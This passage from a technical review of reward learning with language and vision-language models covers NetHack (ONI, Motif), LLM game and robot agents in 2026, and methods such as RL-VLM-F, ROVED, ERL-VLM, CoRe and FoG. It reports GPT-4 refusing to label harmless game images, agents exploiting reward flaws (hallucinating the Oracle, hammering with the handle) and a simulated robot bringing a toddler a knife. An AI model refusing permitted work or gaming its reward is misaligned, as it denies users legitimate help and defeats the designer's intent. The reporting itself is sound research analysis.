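Training would be far too slow if it waited for the language model to label every observation. A run covers two billion game steps in 19 to 20 hours. In that time, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 labels about 810,000 captions, or roughly 12 per second. That is about 0.04% of the observations, and at this rate one server would need about five and a half years to label them all. An older GPU labels half as many. Any method that calls a language model at every step would be slow for the same reason, whether the model returns a score, a goal or an action.

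The labelling runs alongside the game, so the system keeps 80 to 95% of its original speed. This also avoids the need for the billion steps of play that went into Motif's recordings.

The three variants differ in the question they put to the language model and in how they turn the answer into a reward:

| Variant | Question | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| ONI-retrieval | Is this message helpful? | The stored label, 1 or 0. Messages without a label get 0 |
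| ONI-classification | Is this message helpful? | 1 if a small network puts the probability of "helpful" above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| ONI-ranking | Which of these two messages is better? | A Bradley-Terry score, normalised with running averages |

All three divide the reward by the cube of the message count, as Motif does.

The classifier matched Motif on the game score and on both staircase tasks. It did less well on the Oracle task, but agents can succeed there by hallucinating the Oracle, so the difference may only mean that Motif's agents were better at doing that. Zheng and colleagues also trained agents without any environment reward, and the classifier beat Motif on three of the four measures they used, which were experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of places explored.

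The lookup table came surprisingly close to the classifier, although it can't generalise to a message that differs by even one letter. In the test that discarded 99% of the labels, this weakness made the table's results collapse, but not the classifier's.

### Does the annotator need pairs?

Ranking did not perform significantly better than the classifier, even though yes-or-no labels can't express degrees. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this limitation rarely matters in their tasks, which take place so early in the game that agents see only a small fraction of NetHack's messages. They expect ranking to help more where observations are more varied.

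Even so, the agents saw tens of thousands of different messages, which probably describe relatively few kinds of event. Many report a kill or a find with different names and numbers. This would also explain why the table needs many more labels than the classifier, which can learn the kind of event from a few wordings.

ONI's ranking variant wasn't an ideal test of pairs either. It labelled fewer examples in the same time because each one contains two captions. It also has to estimate its average and threshold while both the agent and the reward model are changing, whereas Motif can compute them once from a finished dataset. But these disadvantages don't affect the comparison between the classifier and Motif, which uses pairs and benefited from recorded games.

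The classifier's success is harder to reconcile with the poor results of direct scores on NetHack, because both methods judge one moment at a time. The most likely explanation is the wording of the question. Klissarov and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 5 and described only what a higher number means. Zheng and colleagues gave their model a fixed standard by telling it to reserve the positive label for "extremely helpful" messages and put neutral and lukewarm ones in the other group, and by including four labelled examples.

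When a language model compares two moments, it judges each against the other, so nobody has to decide in advance what counts as good enough or know the game well enough to write examples. This may be the main practical reason to use pairs. Someone still has to choose a threshold afterwards, but they can change it without labelling anything again. With ONI's classifier, a designer who finds the standard too strict has to change the prompt and start over.

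In the printed prompt for MetaWorld, one of the four environments, the researchers ask PaliGemma whether one image satisfies the task and then ask the same question about another image. The preference therefore has to come from two separate judgments instead of a real comparison. Since this produced a usable reward, at least some of the study's success with "comparisons" came from the reward model and the Bradley-Terry training, not from comparing.

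The evidence doesn't strongly favor comparisons in early NetHack. They may matter more for a skill like Merchant, where sales vary widely in value and a good deal and a terrible one would get the same yes-or-no label. None of the ONI experiments trained such a skill.

### Language models as players in 2026

The finding that language models are bad at choosing actions no longer holds for the best models. On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a full game of NetHack on its third attempt, in 37,140 game turns (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). By comparison, the hardest staircase task for Motif's agents ends on the fourth level.

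BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games, has a scale for this kind of progress. Cupiał and colleagues explain that an agent's score is based on how likely human players were to win from the dungeon level and experience level it has reached. A new character on the first level scores 0%, and a win scores 100%.

Better models are one reason for the change. In January 2026, Kenny had built an interface by hand for several models and watched them struggle. Astra wrote its own interface, and Kenny didn't contribute to the code or read it. The model sent commands in batches, used helper programs for tedious jobs and kept notes in files. It could also consult outside information, including the game's source code.

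How well a language model plays also depends on its interface. *PRO-LONG* (2026) says that BALROG's official agent sees only the last 16 observations and has no tools. It reports that a coding agent does significantly better on NetHack with a full log of its past play than without one. GPT-4o in 2024 had some recent history and no tools, so the set-up may have caused part of its failure. Cupiał and colleagues' results also suggest this, since GPT-5 reached the Gnomish Mines far more often when it could call ready-made skills.

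One win in three attempts doesn't establish a success rate. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, describe the wins by programs and AI agents so far, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that involved lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Their company, Antithesis, has a system that finds a winning path within five minutes for nearly 80% of starting conditions. The system searches through many possible games, so it isn't comparable with an agent that has one life and can't go back, but its success still weakens the case that NetHack needs a learned reward.

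Other games show a similar trend. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models win this card game more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Months earlier, they could barely win at all. The probes from 2024 would probably also turn out differently now. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra worked out the mechanics of the test's unfamiliar games and recorded them in a compact notation of its own. GPT-4o seemed to lack this kind of understanding.

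### Robots under direct control

Progress with robots has been just as fast but less even. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues found that models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly. They completed 0 to 5.5% of tasks when controlling a robot arm in a simulated kitchen.

By November, language models could control a whole simulated humanoid. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practiced each task for five episodes, then was tested on ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into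 the washing machine.

Comparisons with policies trained specifically for robots give mixed results. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models rank first and second in an index of robot policies. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes an October 2026 simulation in which four leading language models beat robot-specific policies at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a robot-specific policy at general manipulation, which included opening doors and pouring.

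A model that knows what to do in a situation may still not do it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models into six everyday scenarios, once as written hypotheticals and once in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The contrast supports Motif's premise, but it also points to a risk for Motif, because an annotator that misreads images would mislabel them too.

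### What a trained policy still does better

The clearest advantage of a trained policy is speed. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions per second, and that language models make only 0.2 to 0.4 per second, even without reasoning first. A model would need to be 200 to 400 times faster to keep up, so they had to pause the simulation while it answered. In one set of runs in the October simulation, an episode took 32.5 minutes and about 17 planning decisions, or nearly two minutes per decision.

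NetHack doesn't advance until the player acts, so a slow model is at no disadvantage within a game, but it can't play as much. On one GPU, ONI runs 480 games in parallel and takes less than two seconds to play as many steps as there were turns in Astra's entire winning game.

A trained policy can also be very small. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter network for 20 billion steps. It earned 71% of the game's maximum reward without help from a language model. Even the small Llama model in ONI has about 570 times as many parameters, and it uses all of them for every token it writes.

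Larger models cost more to run. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to control a real two-armed robot from camera images. The model succeeded in 90% of attempts at a test where conventional control software succeeded in 30%, and each attempt cost about $5. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, finishing the game cost $571.

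Nearly all the cost of a trained policy comes before its first use. If training costs $F$ and a language model costs $c$ per episode, training pays off after about $F/c$ episodes. An ONI run uses two GPUs for about 20 hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $80, the same as 16 language-model attempts at $5 each. This comparison is only an illustration because the tasks are so different, and it leaves out the engineers' time, which may well be the largest cost. It also assumes that the trained policy can do the task, and no policy trained on a language model's preferences has come close to winning NetHack.

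Reinforcement learning is also designed to improve with practice, whereas language models may not improve this way. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little evidence that models learned from playing the same board game repeatedly. This may already be changing, since the test predates GPT-6 Astra, and Berman and colleagues found that newer models improved on older ones mainly in later attempts, after seeing what went wrong.

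For now, it may be most practical to combine a language model with a trained policy. Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a pretrained policy for the robot arm, deciding whether to follow or override its proposed movements. This worked far better than having the models control the arm directly. Supervision made results slightly worse on tasks the policy could already do, even with the best models, but the strongest models helped on tasks it couldn't do alone. MaestroMotif divides the work in a similar way. As language models get better at acting, they can take over more of the decisions that allow a few seconds' thought. Decisions a robot must make many times a second still need a trained network or a program, and a trained network needs a reward or examples to learn from.

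## Does the method work with images and robots?

NetHack prints a line of text that names the event, so Motif's annotator only has to judge whether the event is good. Camera images have no captions, so the annotator, now a vision-language model (VLM), must first work out what each picture shows. In robot tasks, the right label can depend on a tiny difference in position or contact. A gripper that has closed on a drawer handle looks almost the same as one that has stopped just short of it, but only the first can pull the drawer open.

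A program could write captions from a simulator's internal state, but some states are hard to put into words. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of folding cloth, where a description would have to track many points on the fabric. Its method shows the pictures to a vision-language model (VLM) instead, and several later studies compare their methods with it.

### Comparing two pictures

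In RL-VLM-F, the designer supplies only a goal, such as "to open the drawer". The system then repeats this cycle:

1. The agent practises and stores a picture of each step.
2. Every few thousand steps, the system draws pairs of stored pictures at random.
3. The VLM describes both pictures and explains whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
4. A second prompt repeats this explanation and asks for a label: first, second, or unsure.
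5. A reward model that reads images trains on the labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the system rescores all the stored experience.

Like ONI, this system labels the agent's own attempts during training. It discards pairs that the VLM can't rank, whereas Motif treats them as ties. Splitting the query into two prompts improved agents' performance on three of the four tasks tested, compared with asking for the label straight away.

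Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. Gemini-Pro produced the labels for every task except cloth folding, where it did poorly, so they used GPT-4V instead. The agents' only reward was the one learned from these labels. Over five training runs per task, they outperformed agents trained on scores the vision-language model gave directly and agents trained on the similarity between the image and the goal.

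The researchers also trained agents on labels from a simulated judge, a program that compared the two moments using the benchmark's hand-written reward function. Agents trained on the VLM's labels performed as well or better on six of the seven tasks. On the sweeping task, they performed better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's reward function was at fault, because it includes a bonus for grasping the cube, even though the robot can push the cube into the hole without grasping it.

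Direct scores failed on the drawer task. The VLM probably gave most early attempts 0, so the reward model learned to output 0 for everything. Comparisons can avoid this problem because one failed attempt may still be closer to success than another.

However, the researchers made the images much easier to judge than real camera images. In the three robot-arm tasks, they made the robot transparent, moved the camera to show the object clearly, and started the gripper close to the object. The VLM therefore only had to judge where the drawer or cube was, not whether the gripper was touching it. The policy received exact coordinates from the simulator, so it didn't have to interpret images.

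### How often the labels are right

Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by how far apart the two pictures were in real progress. The VLM gave more correct labels than incorrect ones on every task, and its accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, provide percentages. They averaged label accuracy over ten simulated tasks, seven with a robot arm and three with cloth, rope or water, and counted a label as correct if the VLM preferred the option with more of the task completed:

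| What the VLM compared | Correct | Incorrect | No preference | Correct when it stated a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% | 73% |
| Short videos | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% | 77% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. Videos mainly increased how often the VLM gave a preference, and hardly changed the share of wrong labels.

The reward model can probably still learn the general direction of progress with an error rate of about one in four, because many of the errors are likely to involve pairs that are nearly equal. It is more likely to go wrong over short distances, and Wang and colleagues found that their learned rewards had many small dips along a successful attempt. These dips should matter most in precise tasks. When Ni and colleagues reran RL-VLM-F, its agents always opened the drawer but inserted a peg into a hole in only 14.7% of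 attempts.

Hidden objects cause further errors. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, had GPT-4 compare moments from a simulated desk with a robot arm, and repeated each comparison from a second camera angle. The two answers agreed for 69.7% of 200,000 pairs, and the researchers discarded the rest. Suppose that there were only two possible answers and that each view gave the right one with probability $p$, independently of the other. Then

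$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.697,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.81$, and the labels that survived would be about 95% correct. The true figure is probably lower, because a misconception about the scene would affect both views. The pairs were also easier than average, since hand-written rules had selected them for a clear contrast between interesting and uninteresting moments.

Simple game graphics can confuse a VLM too. In MiniHack, a set of small tasks built on NetHack, GPT-4 sometimes mistook the entrance staircase for the exit, much as Llama 2 had misread a message about a staircase. GPT-4 also sometimes refused to label pictures of the default character, possibly because its horned helmet looked demonic. Sancaktar and colleagues replaced the entrance staircase with ordinary floor and the character with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt.

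### Teaching the annotator to see

Klissarov and colleagues got a success rate of only 15% on the same sweeping task, called "sweep-into" in the MetaWorld benchmark, with PaliGemma as annotator. They traced the problem to perception by measuring how well the model could predict captions for pictures of the task. Its perplexity was 16.03, which means its average uncertainty about each next piece of text was that of a choice among 16 equally likely options.

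PaliGemma became a better judge after training on about 100 pictures with captions written by GPT-4o. The training included no preference labels, so PaliGemma's main weakness was apparently in recognising what was in the pictures. Its results even improved on one of the four general tests, which uses diagrams.

By contrast, training the same model to act made it lose its general knowledge. To train it, the researchers replaced its least-used tokens with codes for robot movements. The loss is plausible because captioning is close to what PaliGemma could already do, while the movement codes were new to it.

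### Saving the expensive judge for hard cases

In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report that a large vision-language model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, takes about 5 seconds per query, so 20,000 queries made one at a time take about 28 hours. Their system, ROVED, gets most of its labels from a much smaller model that converts images and text into embeddings. ROVED adds up the similarity between each image in a clip and the task description, then labels the clip with the higher total as the better one. This takes less than 0.009 seconds, but the labels are noisy.

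ROVED decides which labels to trust by checking them against the reward model. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a probability of $P$, the disagreement is $-\ln P$. There are three cases:

- If the disagreement is below a lower threshold, ROVED keeps the label.
- If it is above $3\ln 10 \approx 6.9$, which means that $P$ is less than 0.001, ROVED assumes that the label is wrong and reverses it.
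- If it is in between, ROVED may send the pair to an expensive judge, called the oracle, as long as the budget allows.

The oracle's answers also improve the embedding model. Ghosh and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and train small extra layers on these answers. The layers also learn to infer which action led from one image to the next. Without this second task, performance rose, then fell as the agent moved on to behaviour that the early labels didn't cover.

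On most of the eight MetaWorld tasks, ROVED needed half as many oracle labels as PEBBLE, a standard method that relies entirely on the oracle. It needed 66.6% fewer on sweep-into and 80% fewer on drawer opening. An embedding model adapted to opening a door also transferred to the drawer task, where 2,500 oracle labels worked as well as 25,000. In separate tests with Gemini-1.5-Pro as the oracle, cutting queries from 20,000 to 10,000 did not make the agents perform worse.

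The oracle in the main experiments was probably a program, since the experiments allowed up to 30,000 comparisons per task, far more than people could reasonably label. A program doesn't get tired or misread a picture, so the savings could be different with human judges.

The selection rule also has a weakness. The reward model learns largely from automatic labels, so it can pick up their systematic mistakes. If it then makes the same mistake as the model that produced the labels, ROVED detects no disagreement and doesn't send the pair to the oracle. Sending the oracle a small random sample of the pairs whose automatic labels were trusted would reveal such errors.

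### Ratings instead of comparisons

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, argue that comparisons are inefficient because each one requires the VLM to process two clips but yields little information. When the clips are similar in quality, the VLM often invents a preference or gives no label. Their system, ERL-VLM, instead has Gemini-1.5-Pro rate one picture or clip at a time, usually as bad, average or good.

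The reward model then has to explain the ratings. Let $R$ be the total reward that it predicts for a clip, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$ be the boundaries of rating $i$. The predicted probability of that rating is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{-(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-(R-b_j)(R-b_{j+1})}}.$$

The exponent in the numerator is positive only when $R$ lies between the two boundaries, so the rating whose range contains $R$ is the most likely.

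Early in training nearly every attempt is bad, and the reward model can end up predicting "bad" for everything. Luu and colleagues therefore include every rating level in each training batch and give rare ratings more weight. They also replace the usual logarithmic loss with $2(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the VLM's rating. This change helped more than any other. When $P = 0.01$, the logarithmic loss is 4.6 but the new loss is only 1.98, so a single wrong rating can do less damage.

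ERL-VLM was tested on three categories of tasks from MetaWorld and four from ALFRED, a simulated household where a robot follows written instructions. It beat the other VLM-based methods on six of the seven. RL-VLM-F did about as well as ERL-VLM at opening the drawer but learned almost nothing in ALFRED. RL-VLM-F had only about 75 comparisons per ALFRED task, so this result mainly suggests that ratings work better than comparisons when labels are very scarce.

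Ni and colleagues found the opposite when they gave each method about 5,000 labels per MetaWorld task. Averaged over seven tasks, RL-VLM-F succeeded in 56.8% of attempts and ERL-VLM in 37.0%. Both methods had fewer labels than in their original MetaWorld experiments, so neither figure shows the method at its best. The two studies don't establish that either kind of label is better in general.

The best number of rating levels also depends on the task. Two worked best for sweep-into, where the puck is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for the drawer, which can be partly open. Four gave worse results on both tasks. With ratings, the designer has to choose the number of levels before labelling, whereas comparisons work the same way for both tasks.

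### Joining a program to a learned reward

CoRe, the system by Ni and colleagues, adds two rewards together. GPT-4.1 mini writes the first as a program, using descriptions of the state variables. The second comes from a reward model that learns from short videos and is meant to capture what the program leaves out.

The system generates four candidate programs in each of five rounds. Eureka would train an agent with each candidate and keep the one whose agent completes the task most successfully. Ni and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong, in which a robot that should hammer in a nail may learn to hit it with the handle. CoRe instead keeps the program that agrees with the most preference labels, which means giving the preferred clip in a labelled pair a higher total reward. This is also much faster because it uses existing clips and doesn't train new agents.

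The labels come from Gemini 2.0 Flash and contain errors, but the test can tolerate them if they are random. Suppose that 77% of the labels are correct. A perfect program would agree with 77% of them, and a program that ranks 80% of pairs correctly would agree with

$$0.77 \times 0.80 + 0.23 \times 0.20 = 0.66.$$

With 500 labels, chance would typically move each figure by only about two percentage points, so the better program would almost certainly score higher. But if Gemini consistently failed to detect that the robot was using the handle, the test wouldn't detect it either.

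The learned part must also work out which moments in a video were good, because each label covers the whole video. CoRe therefore also has the VLM estimate how complete the task looks in each frame, and trains the reward model to spread its reward over the frames in similar proportions. These estimates are too noisy to use as a reward, with an average correlation of 0.48 with real progress. But using them in training raised the learned reward's correlation with progress from 0.56 to 0.77, and adding the program raised it to 0.88.

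The success rates show how much each part contributes:

| Reward | Sweep-into | Button press | Hammer | Peg insertion | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 93.3% | 59.3% | 54.0% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| Learned from videos alone | 94.0% | 8.7% | 49.3% | 36.0% | 59.0% |
| Both (CoRe) | 97.3% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Hand-written by the benchmark's designers | 98.0% | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

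The program did better on most of these tasks, but the learned reward did better at folding cloth, where progress is easier to see than to calculate. CoRe used 500 labels for each task in the table, a tenth as many as RL-VLM-F in the same study, and the model queries cost an average of $0.37 per training run. Each task had only three runs, but the gaps on the harder tasks are large.

CoRe doesn't need the simulator's source code, but its program still needs variables such as the position of the nail, so it loses part of the advantage of using images. Someone has to provide these variables when the robot is used outside the simulator.

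### Tests on physical robots

Ni and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical UR5 robot arm without further training, giving each policy 20 attempts per task. CoRe's policies opened a drawer in 90% of attempts, turned a dial in 70% and used a hammer successfully in 80%. In a matching simulation, they succeeded in 100%, 75% and 90%. The best competing methods on the physical arm reached 80%, 45% and 35%. CoRe's lead on the drawer is two attempts and could easily be chance, but its lead with the hammer is too large for that.

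These tests show that the policies can work on a real arm. They provide little evidence that a VLM can judge real camera images, because the reward model learned from simulated images and wasn't used once the policies were trained. The policies didn't have to interpret raw images either, because printed markers or colour detection supplied the positions of the objects.

Luu and colleagues tested the annotator more directly. People recorded 50 demonstrations by remote control for each of three tasks on a physical Sawyer arm. Gemini rated the camera images, a reward model learned from the ratings, and a policy learned from the recordings and this reward model without any new practice. This policy opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for a policy that learned from the same recordings with a reward only at the end, and 23% for one that only imitated the demonstrations. Gemini's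 ratings of real images therefore contained useful information, but the robot also needed human demonstrations.

Sancaktar and colleagues expect VLMs to do better on realistic images than on simulated ones because VLMs are trained on many photographs. They may be right, but VLMs can still make mistakes about contact in realistic images, as the earlier toy monkey example shows.

### From single goals to sets of skills

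Most of these systems learn one task from one goal, and the goal usually describes a result, such as an open drawer. A MaestroMotif description like the Merchant's specifies a way of behaving with no natural end. Two of the studies are closer to the Merchant's description because they guide behaviour without naming a task.

SENSEI adapts Motif to images and rewards whatever the annotator finds "interesting". For the simulated desk, the prompt defines this as holding or pushing objects, pressing buttons, opening the drawer or building a stack. The recordings come from an agent that seeks out situations it can't yet predict, so they require neither a game score nor human players, which partly answers Zheng and colleagues' objection to Motif's recordings. But an agent that sought only unpredictable situations mostly stretched its arm, and SENSEI did better when its recordings contained more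 interactions with objects.

There are no captions to count, so SENSEI replaces Motif's count with a bonus for uncertainty:

$$r = r^{\text{int}} + \beta u,$$

where $u$ measures how much several networks disagree about what will happen next. The weight $\beta$ is small while the agent is somewhere dull and larger once it has found something interesting. The agent therefore goes to the interesting place first and experiments there. Without the bonus, an agent in MiniHack carried a key to a chest and then hovered beside it. Standing there with the key already earned a high reward, and opening the chest would have ended the episode. With the bonus, the agent opened the chest much more often. On the desk, it also interacted with most objects more than agents driven only by novelty did.

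The researchers then let GPT-4o write its own description of what would be interesting on the desk, and the agent interacted with the objects about as often as before. So a designer may not need to write the description, although the hand-written rules for selecting pairs had probably supplied some of the same knowledge.

Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, do train a set of skills. Their system, FoG, builds on a method called METRA that invents skills without any description. Each skill is a direction $z$ in a learned map $\phi$ of the possible states, and the agent earns reward for moving in that direction. FoG multiplies this reward by a score $f$ for the new state $s'$:

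$$r = f(s')\,\big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)\cdot z.$$

The score is 1 for a desirable state and, in the main experiments, 0 for an undesirable one. For images, the score comes from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The designer writes two short descriptions, and CLIP computes which one better matches the picture.

METRA rewards variety, so a simulated two-legged cheetah trained with it learned to flip over in more than 70% of episodes, which could damage a real robot. When Yang and colleagues used the descriptions "agent flips over" and "agent stands normally", the learned skills covered about as much ground and rarely involved flipping. With an alternative method that learned from demonstrations, the cheetah still flipped in more than 35% of episodes, because the method's classifier relied on the colour of the ground. When the researchers used the foundation model's scores as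 the only reward, the agent learned to hold still.

This prohibition is stronger than the Merchant's warning about theft. A cheetah on its back earns no reward for moving until it is upright again, but a thief in NetHack can immediately earn a reward for a sale. The rule works because the images show that the cheetah is flipped for as long as it stays that way.

FoG can also handle descriptions that are hard to turn into a formula. The researchers asked for a humanoid that moves in a "twisted" posture, and ten people who watched videos chose FoG's version as more twisted 90% of the time. They judged only the finished behaviour and supplied no training labels.

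The studies differ in what the designer writes, who supplies the labels and what the agent learns:

| Study | What the designer describes | Source of the labels or scores | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One goal | Gemini-Pro or GPT-4V | One task |
| Klissarov and colleagues, robot tasks | One goal | PaliGemma | One task |
| Luu and colleagues | One goal, or 20 household instructions | Gemini-1.5-Pro | One task, or one policy for all 20 instructions |
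| Ghosh and colleagues | One goal | Embedding model, plus an oracle (probably simulated) or Gemini-1.5-Pro | One task |
| Ni and colleagues | One task, with pictures of the start and the goal | Gemini 2.0 Flash | One task |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | An environment and what is interesting in it | GPT-4 | One way of exploring |
| Yang and colleagues | A wanted and an unwanted behaviour | CLIP, or code by ChatGPT or Claude | Many unnamed skills |

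None of these experiments trains a set of skills as MaestroMotif does, with a separate description for each skill and a program that recombines them for new tasks. The household experiment by Luu and colleagues comes closest. A single reward model and a single policy take the current instruction as input, such as picking up an egg or cooling it in the fridge, and each scene requires two instructions in a row. But the benchmark fixes the order of the instructions, and the agent started with three human demonstrations of each task.

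FoG has the opposite limitation. Yang and colleagues trained a controller that chooses among the cheetah's skills and adapts quickly to new tasks. But the skills have no names or descriptions, so a language model could not pick the right one from an instruction the way it does when writing a program for MaestroMotif.
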